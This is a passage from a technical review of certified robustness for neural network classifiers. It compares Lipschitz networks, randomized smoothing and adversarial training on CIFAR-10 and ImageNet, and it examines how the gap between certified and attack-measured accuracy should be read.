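In theory, the constraint need not rule out useful functions. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Murari and colleagues about ReLU networks that have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and add each layer's output to its input. On a bounded region, these networks can approximate any single-output function with the same constant. The question is still open for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

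### LipNeXt

For years Lipschitz networks were small and did badly on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters by changing how training keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. Each update multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation, which gives another orthogonal matrix. Computing the rotation exactly requires an infinite sum and takes a lot of computation, but updates in large networks are so small that the first few terms give a close approximation. The remaining errors build up, so after each pass through the training data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

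Convolutions were a second obstacle. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image to combine neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. Between orthogonal layers, it moves a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each direction. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

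The table gives LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 could alter one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step each.

| Parameters | Training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | original only | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | original only | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
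| 256 million | original and generated | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | original and generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Quadrupling the parameters while training only on the original images raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on CIFAR-10, a small dataset. Adding images from an image-generating diffusion model to the training set raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest. The best network's 92.7% and 81.7% therefore depend on generated data as well as on size.

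Adding training data brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, gaining ten points would take four times as many images, and gaining twenty would take sixteen times as many.

ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for each of two radii, without generated images. The network for radius 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. The one for radius 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0%, so it misclassified most unaltered photographs, and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. The best earlier Lipschitz network at radius 1 had reached only 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy. At radius 36/255, BRONet, with 86 million parameters,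 had reached a certified accuracy of 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them, so LipNeXt improved on the better result by only 0.5 points.

The scaling experiments used 400 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. At a depth of 32 layers, widening the network from 64 million to about a billion parameters raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth was less useful, as going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width changed certified accuracy from 26.9% to 26.8%.

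On all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 points. At that rate, reaching 30% would take about six more doublings, or well over 100 billion parameters. This is a rough projection from a single doubling, and generated images might well change it. As of December 2026, no later Lipschitz network appears to have beaten LipNeXt's results.

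All these certificates assume that L is 1. Some certifiers estimate how much a weight matrix can stretch its input with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large, so Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach it from above. They also point out that LipNeXt trains with reduced-precision numbers, so its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A single rounding in its number format, bfloat16, can be off by about 0.4%. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by that much, L would be about 1.13 and the reported radii 13% too large. The real error may be much smaller, because rounding errors partly cancel.

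Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that a certifier using exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because the network rounds. He found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier that computed exactly. Someone who controlled the weights could also make that certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's own certifier accounts for the network's rounding. It rejected every certificate for which he had a counterexample and took only milliseconds per input. He tested it on networks of fully connected layers, which are simpler than LipNeXt.

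### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing uses an existing network, called the base classifier, and places no constraint on its weights. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier outputs most often. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that this prediction is stable within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of the majority class. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.99 becomes 2.33.

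Suppose the base classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". An attacker who shifts the photograph by a distance r shifts the noisy copies with it. The old and new distributions of copies overlap, which limits how far the share labeled "cat" can fall. The share falls fastest if the region labeled "cat" ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For a share of p, that boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original photograph. When r equals this distance, the shifted photograph lies on the boundary and the vote is tied, so "cat" keeps its majority for any smaller r.

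With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. The same argument gives a lower bound of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) on the vote after a shift of size r, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states in an equivalent form. A shift of 0.25 would leave "cat" with at least 91% of the vote.

Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues point out that applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's share of the vote gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The radius is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, but here the noise determines that constant. The base classifier can therefore be a transformer, even though standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

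### Samples, caps and abstentions

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it from N noisy copies of the input. It then uses a lower confidence bound, a value that p exceeds with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1. The chance of N identical votes is p to the power N, and setting this to 0.001 gives the highest lower bound that N votes can support at 99.9% confidence. That bound limits the radius that can be certified.

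| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest radius, σ = 0.25 | Largest radius, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 3.81 |

Each tenfold increase in samples raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the previous one did. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 0% on MNIST from radius 1.0 upwards when σ = 0.25. This result is consistent with a cap just below 1 and is little evidence of how fragile the digits' classifications are beyond that distance.

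If the lower bound on p is ½ or less, the certifier abstains because the votes don't establish that the leading class has a majority. Suppose "cat" gets 55 votes out of 100. At 99.9% confidence, the true share could still be below ½, so the certifier abstains. With 5,500 votes out of 10,000, the lower bound is about 0.53, which gives a certificate with a radius of only about 0.02. Abstentions count as errors in certified accuracy, and in deployment they leave the user without an answer.

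The certificate covers the ideal smoothed classifier, which takes its vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A program that samples a finite number can still abstain on an altered input inside the certified radius. Near the edge of that radius, the true vote may be almost tied, so the program may need many more samples to determine the winner.

A larger σ raises the cap, but it also hides more of the image. At σ = 0.25, the noise typically moves each colour value by about 64 brightness steps out of 255. Some images remain recognisable under much more noise than others, so a single σ suits few of them well. Choosing σ for each input would help, but an attacker who changes the input might also change σ, and the original proof requires a fixed σ.

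*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proved that the radius is still valid if σ stays constant within it. The method uses two smoothed classifiers. One picks σ from a short list and certifies how far the input can move before that choice might change. The other classifies the input using the chosen σ and certifies a radius for that prediction. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the total chance of error is at most the sum of the two separate chances. The method takes about 60% more computation per prediction than standard smoothing. On CIFAR-10 it improved certified accuracy by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to 48%.

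### Removing the noise first

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. In 2020 Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The proof still applies because it holds for any base classifier, and a denoiser followed by a classifier is itself a classifier.

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that both parts could be existing models. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise in many steps. Their method picks the step whose noise level matches σ, has the model estimate the clean image in a single step, and passes the estimate to a pre-trained classifier. On ImageNet, this certified 54.3% of images at radius 1 and 29.5% at radius 2, according to a comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*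 (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026). DensePure, another 2022 method, uses more denoising steps and can take a vote over several denoised versions. It certified 67.0% and 42.2% in the same comparison.

Extra denoising steps reduce accuracy as well as speed. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested variants of these methods with an ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary images. The extra steps added more randomness and lowered clean accuracy. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but, surprisingly, lowered clean accuracy further. The extra votes strengthened the majority on images that were already easy to classify.

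Hedayatnia and colleagues studied the denoiser's errors. When it misjudges the noise, the cleaned image differs from the original by that error multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between original and cleaned versions grew steadily with σ, so the classifier received images less and less like those it was trained on. To address this, they search for noise that makes the denoised image especially confusing to the classifier, then train the classifier on the results. They report record certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

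Sun and colleagues report ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The comparison by Emmanouilidis and colleagues includes neither of these 2025 methods. Among the methods it includes, DensePure still has the highest accuracy at both radii, four years after its release.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. It approximates the network near the input with a linear function and uses this to calculate how the noise spreads through the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10 it reports certifying 81.0% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 3 (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes), compared with 29.2% for the best sampling method in its comparison. A gain this large calls for caution. A linear approximation of a deep network has some error, and the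 radii are strict guarantees only if the method also bounds that error.

### Certificates in latent space

Emmanouilidis and colleagues instead use the internal features of a pre-trained network. An encoder turns an image into a list of features, which is a point in the latent space. Their classifier fits an ellipsoid to each class in this space, using the mean and spread of the class's features. It assigns an image to the class with the best score, which depends on the distance from the image's features to the ellipsoid, the ellipsoid's size, and how common the class is. The geometry of the ellipsoids gives an exact formula for how far the features can move without changing the predicted class.

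But the attacker can change the features only by changing the image, so the method converts the latent radius into an input radius by dividing it by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near that image. If the features can safely move by 2 and the encoder stretches changes by at most 4, the image can safely change by 0.5. The certificate still covers only ℓ2 changes to the input, even though the features may represent rotation, lighting and other meaningful properties. Emmanouilidis and colleagues list other norms and semantic attacks as open problems.

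The reported accuracies are high. On CIFAR-10, the method certifies 78.2% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best smoothed model in the comparison. On ImageNet, it certifies 45.7% at radius 1 and 31.1% at radius 2. But these figures depend on CLEVER's estimate of the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which CLEVER gets by sampling slopes around the image and extrapolating to the steepest. If the true steepest slope exceeds that estimate, the certified radius is too large. The radius in latent space is proved, but the radius in input space isn't guaranteed until someone replaces the estimate with a proved upper bound.

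A second theorem in the paper bounds certified accuracy on future data by comparing the real features with an idealised mixture of Gaussian distributions, one per class. If the two differ by at most ε in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, certified accuracy on the real features is at most √(ε/2) lower than on the ideal ones. With a divergence of 0.02, it could be up to ten percentage points lower. Emmanouilidis and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption with a statistical test for normality, which every class passed. The test found no clear departure from a Gaussian, but that result doesn't put a limit on ε.

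### Certainty, cost and radius

The table compares published results on ImageNet. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured the times, which are for certifying one image.

| Method | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 2 | Time per image | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36.5 minutes | holds with a stated probability |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing | 54.3% | 29.5% | 25.6 minutes | holds with a stated probability |
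| Latent-space classifier | 45.7% | 31.1% | 2.7 minutes | depends on an estimated constant |
| LipNeXt | 22.4% | not reported | one run of the network | deterministic |

Smoothing can produce a false certificate, but the chance of this is easy to reduce. Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because about one certificate in 1,000 may be false. With 100,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.25, lowering that chance to one in a million reduces the largest radius from 0.95 to 0.91, and doubling the number of samples restores it. For most uses, a one-in-a-million chance of statistical error would probably matter less than the chance of a programming mistake or a badly chosen threat model.

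Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for weak spots in a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier. They gave 1% of the training images a plausible wrong label and checked which of these labels the classifier had learned. They then tried to restore the original answers with small changes to the images. The mean certified radius was 0.449 on ordinary images but only 0.061 on the mislabelled ones. None of their attacks succeeded inside a certified radius, but the results show that some inputs can have almost no protection even when the average radius is much larger.

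Computation time is a stronger objection to smoothing. A prediction without a certificate takes around 100 runs of the network, and Hu and colleagues report that a certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands. Most researchers have therefore tested smoothing on no more than 1,000 images. At 25.6 minutes each, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images one after another would take nearly two and a half years.

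Smoothing has a clear lead at large radii on ImageNet, partly because its base classifiers can be the best pre-trained models available. LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet and had a clean accuracy of 41.0% at this radius. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, and the smoothed models that Emmanouilidis and colleagues list have between 54.4% and 60.2% at 0.5.

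*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a task closer to practical use, labelling every pixel of a street scene. The paper's Lipschitz network took about 0.1 seconds per image and certified 81.8% of pixels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. Smoothing an unconstrained network took about a minute per image. It certified 83.1% of pixels with 80 runs per image, but another setting with 60 runs certified only 53.5%. At a radius of 0.17, smoothing with 120 runs certified 84.8%, compared with 77.3% for the Lipschitz network.

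They also compared the two certificates on photographs of pets, using the same Lipschitz network for both. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did. This suggests that smoothing did well on the street scenes with so few samples largely because it could use a more accurate network.

Massena and colleagues tested a Lipschitz network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. It took about 0.05 seconds per image, fast enough to assist a surgeon during a procedure. But at a radius of 0.1, the certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels under attack.

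## Attack experiments and the measured gap

A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Researchers most often compare classifiers on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The best classifier in this setting withstands standard attacks on about 74% of test images, while the best certified accuracy in a recent comparison is about 40%. But the two figures come from very different networks, and much of the gap would remain even if each network's certified accuracy equalled its true robust accuracy.

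### How an attack searches

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs the network's weights, because it calculates how each input value affects the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. At each step it moves every input value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has moved by more than ε in total, the attack pulls it back to the limit. For an ℓ∞ radius, the update is

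δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε),

where δ is the change so far, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and clip cuts each value off at ±ε.

The earlier linear classifier, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, has an exact ℓ∞ radius of 2/7, or about 0.286, at an input whose score is 2. With ε = 0.3 and step size α = 0.1, PGD lowers x₁ and x₂ by 0.3 each in three steps. The score falls by 2.1 and the class changes. With ε = 0.25, the score falls by only 1.75, and the attack fails because no change of that size can succeed. In a deep network, the slope varies from point to point, so PGD may stop at a local peak of the loss even when a higher peak elsewhere would change the class. Restarting from random points helps but cannot cover the whole region.

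PGD also fails when the gradient carries no information. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. Adversarial examples can still exist, since raising a value from 0.24 to 0.27 makes it round to 0.3 instead of 0.2. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient and put it back when testing the result. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence, like this one, is called an adaptive attack. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to break several published defences that had only made the gradients useless to attackers.

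Attacks on defences that add random noise inside the network need a different adaptation: they must average over many draws of the noise. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* that attackers have often beaten uncertified defences this way, and that many defences that adapt to each input at run time have also failed against tailored attacks. Brau and colleagues describe the same pattern for denoisers and for detectors of unusual inputs, some of which failed against attacks that were merely better tuned.

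Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack in 2020 to make evaluations less dependent on the attacker's skill. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One of these raises the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if the network multiplies all its scores by a constant. The ratio helps when scores are very large. If the correct class leads by 200, for example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the ordinary loss to zero and the gradient vanishes. The third attack looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. An image counts towards empirical robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

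AutoAttack has no settings for the user to adjust. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), researchers have run it on more than 50 models, and it is the standard test for RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. Shortened runs change the result slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only three of the attacks and a quarter of the test images to save computation, and its accuracies were about half a point above the leaderboard's.

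Developers can tune a defence to pass a fixed test, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. In an older copy of the leaderboard on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the lowest recorded accuracy equals the AutoAttack accuracy for both of the top two networks, at 71.07% and 70.69%. This is mildly reassuring, though it may only mean that few people had tried to find a stronger attack.

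### Adversarial training and the 74% record

Nearly all networks that do well under AutoAttack come from adversarial training. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones scored 4.8 to 7.8 points lower on clean images at this radius.

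Bartoldson and colleagues set the 74% record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict accuracy under AutoAttack from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of its generated images. Using these laws, they found that earlier record holders had used their computation inefficiently. One of their new networks beat the old record of 71% with 20% less training computation, and their best reached 74%. In June 2026 *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the 74% network first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

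The same laws predict that accuracy will rise slowly with more computation and level off near 90%. From a small test with people, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some attacks at this radius change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. If they are right, the choice of radius accounts for about ten points of the shortfall from 100%, and no classifier should be expected to recover them. The forecast is extrapolated from AutoAttack results, so a stronger attack would lower both the 74% and the predicted plateau.

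Adversarial training can reduce its loss in two ways. It can make the region around an image safe, or it can reshape the network so that PGD no longer finds the unsafe points. The training loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the points that the attack found. Testing with a different attack catches some of the networks that are still unsafe. But networks with hidden counterexamples, like those in SoundnessBench, can pass a suite of attacks and still fail against a different one.

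Networks with nearly equal average robustness can also differ considerably in their most fragile predictions. Jung and Szyller repeated their experiment with mislabelled training images on three kinds of adversarially trained network. With 1% of the labels changed, all three had similar robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, between 49.8% and 52.7%. On the network trained with plain PGD, an ordinary attack changed 36.8% of correct answers. A change within the same limit restored the true label on 91.1% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned, and half the limit was enough for 61.1% of them. For TRADES, a training method that explicitly balances clean accuracy against stability, the share restored within the full limit was only 64.3%. These images are weak spots by construction, since each has a label that similar images contradict, and the experiment doesn't cast doubt on the average.

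### Matching the norm and the radius

Comparing proofs with attacks requires the same dataset, norm and radius, and preferably the same network. The norm matters most for inputs with many values, because an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d on an input with d values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4, and an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step.

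LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% at that ℓ2 radius is not directly comparable to the 74% accuracy that survives ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, because the ℓ∞ attacker can shift each value about 12 times as far as the certificate guarantees. The higher certified figure therefore does not show that proven robustness has overtaken robustness measured by attacks.

An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Dhar and colleagues report that ordinary randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, one of their baselines, certifies 54.1% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 but only 9.3% at 1.5. Converting its certificates would therefore give less than 10% at the standard ℓ∞ radius. Converting in the other direction loses just as much. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into a single value, so an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or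 about 0.03.

### The same network under attack and under proof

Two 2026 studies measured attack accuracy and certified accuracy on the same networks. Both used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teachers were adversarially trained, so they did well under attack but were very hard to verify. The students had the same seven-layer architecture and also trained on interval bounds, which made them easier to verify.

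In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained students to match the teacher's features, the activations just before the last layer, with CC-Dist as his main method. AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead gives the student an attacked image and trains it to output the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the clean one. This sets a finite target for the difference between the student's class scores. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the target difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger difference. Melis and colleagues suspect that the finite target makes training smoother.

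All the figures in this table are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record holder | adversarial, with generated images | about 94% | 74% | no published figure in these studies |
| CC-Dist teacher | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% of 500 images |
| AD-CERT teacher | adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | none of 10 images |
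| CC-Dist student | certified, with distillation | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT student | certified, with distillation | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ norm | 54.8% | not reported | 40.4% |

The drop from the record holder's 74% accuracy under attack to the AD-CERT student's 35.8% certified accuracy has three parts. The first 32 points separate the record holder from the AD-CERT teacher and reflect the record holder's larger size, extra data and longer training. Proofs play no role in this part, because both models are adversarially trained and both figures come from AutoAttack. Another 5.3 points separate the teacher from its student, which has the same architecture but was trained for provability. The last 0.85 points separate the student's accuracy under attack from its certified accuracy, and only this part can be due to loose proofs or missed attacks.

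A certified network with the record holder's size and data might do much better than the small students, which would change the split. De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks for the ℓ∞ norm benefit from generated images, as LipNeXt does for ℓ2, so provable networks may recover some of the 32 points. SortNet's lead of 4.6 points over the AD-CERT student also shows that architecture matters. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

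Certified training reduces clean accuracy far more than accuracy under attack. The AD-CERT student scores 19.9 points lower than its teacher on undisturbed images, but 5.3 points lower under attack. For CC-Dist, the drop in clean accuracy is about 23 points. A user who expects few attacks would give up a lot of accuracy for the guarantee.

### What the remaining gap contains

At other radii and on other datasets, the gap within a single network ranges from almost nothing to about six points. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs.

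| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Student | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |
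| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23 |

The gap is also the largest number of adversarial examples AutoAttack can have missed. On MNIST at radius 0.1 it is two images out of 10,000, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it is 85 for the AD-CERT student. AutoAttack is therefore nearly exact for these networks. But certified training makes networks unusually smooth, which probably makes them easier both to verify and to attack thoroughly. Nobody can run the same check on the record holder until a verifier can prove that a substantial share of its predictions are robust.

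The robustness of the teacher models, which did not have certified training, remains highly uncertain. De Palma's verifier had up to 600 seconds per image but proved robustness for none of the first 500 images on the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255, although about 42% of the test images had survived AutoAttack. These experiments can't show how many of the surviving images are truly robust.

Melis and colleagues also put their teachers' certified accuracy at approximately zero, but they checked only ten images per teacher, with 1,000 seconds for each. On TinyImageNet at a radius of 1/255, De Palma proved robustness for 17.4% of 500 images with a similar adversarially trained teacher. If the same share were provable for the AD-CERT teacher, ten random images would all fail about 15% of the time. De Palma's result also shows that robustness can sometimes be proved for adversarially trained networks,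 at least at small radii.

Training settings determine how much of a network's robustness a verifier can prove. Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the interval bounds when training on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Past that point, the networks withstood more attacks, but the verifier could no longer prove the extra robustness, if it was real.

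Melis and colleagues trained both distillation methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the same teacher. CC-Dist had higher accuracy under attack (70.0% versus 68.4%), but AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy (65.2% versus 59.8%). Their claim that matching probabilities can improve certified accuracy by 5.4 points comes from this comparison. But De Palma's CC-Dist networks had reached 64.4% certified accuracy, which reduces AD-CERT's lead to less than a point. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning, or a different teacher, might help CC-Dist.

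A student trained only on clean images doesn't inherit the teacher's robustness. In one experiment without interval bounds, Melis and colleagues trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on clean CIFAR-10 images. The student's clean accuracy was 81.3%, slightly above the teacher's, but under AutoAttack at 8/255 its accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 42.5% for the teacher. Students that also trained on attacked images kept most of the teacher's robustness.

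### Comparisons that mislead

Some published comparisons mix several of these differences. De Palma's comparison of teachers and students contains a small example. It gives the TinyImageNet student an accuracy of 32.3% under attack and a certified accuracy of 32.6%, but sound certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on the same images. According to a note under the table, the certified figure covers only the first 500 test images, while the attack figure covers the whole test set. On the whole test set, the average certified accuracy of these students was 27.6%.

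Dhar and colleagues combine Lipschitz layers with random noise inside the network. One of their plots compares certified accuracy under ℓ2 changes with empirical accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. The empirical curve is higher, and they take this as confirmation that certificates are pessimistic. They attribute the wider gap at large radii to a "norm mismatch", but the mismatch affects nearly the whole plot. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, every ℓ2 change shorter than 0.03 is also a permitted ℓ∞ change, and every permitted ℓ∞ change has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. At ℓ2 radii between those values, each attacker can make changes that the other cannot, so either accuracy could be higher even if both measurements were perfect. The certified radii from 0.25 to 1.5 in their results all fall in this range.

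They also describe the falling curves as a trade-off in which empirical robustness shrinks as the certified radius grows. But each curve shows the same network as the allowed disturbances get larger, so accuracy can only fall or stay level. Showing a trade-off would require comparing different networks at fixed radii.

The certified figures in the plot are also doubtful because of how Dhar and colleagues calculate the radius. They divide the margin by 4, which assumes that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Their argument establishes that bound only for each block. The constants of successive blocks multiply, so the bound for the whole network doubles with every block. Dhar and colleagues report certifying 8.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. Ordinary smoothing would need about 10¹⁶ unanimous votes to reach that radius, so the result probably depends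 on the margin formula.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that classify network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. Smoothing adds noise only to the features a remote attacker directly controls, such as packet sizes and port numbers. One table compares empirical robustness with certified accuracy, and the empirical figure is 17 to 32 points higher in every row. But the empirical figure is a share of the traffic that the model classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy is a share of all traffic. The attack is also limited by an ℓ∞ radius, while the certificate uses an ℓ2 radius with the same numerical value.

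The table below uses other figures from the paper to correct for both differences at a radius of 0.05. The third column is only an estimate because it multiplies the printed empirical figure by the smoothed model's accuracy without an attack.

| Dataset and model | Empirical, as printed | Empirical, share of all traffic | Certified, as printed | Certified at the matching ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
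| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | about 72% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 98.4% | about 87% | 81.7% | 65.0% |

Using the same denominator shrinks the gaps from 24 and 17 points to about 5 each. Matching the norm widens them again, to about 17 and 22. The first dataset has 14 controllable features and the second has 25, so to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 0.19 on the first and 0.25 on the second.

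At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15, the reported certified accuracies for the two datasets are 59.4% and 70.0%. Certifying that radius would require ℓ2 radii of 0.56 and 0.75, respectively. Li used 200 votes per certificate with σ = 0.25, which limits the ℓ2 radius to about 0.46. Certified accuracy at the required ℓ2 radii is therefore zero on both datasets, regardless of the models' predictions.

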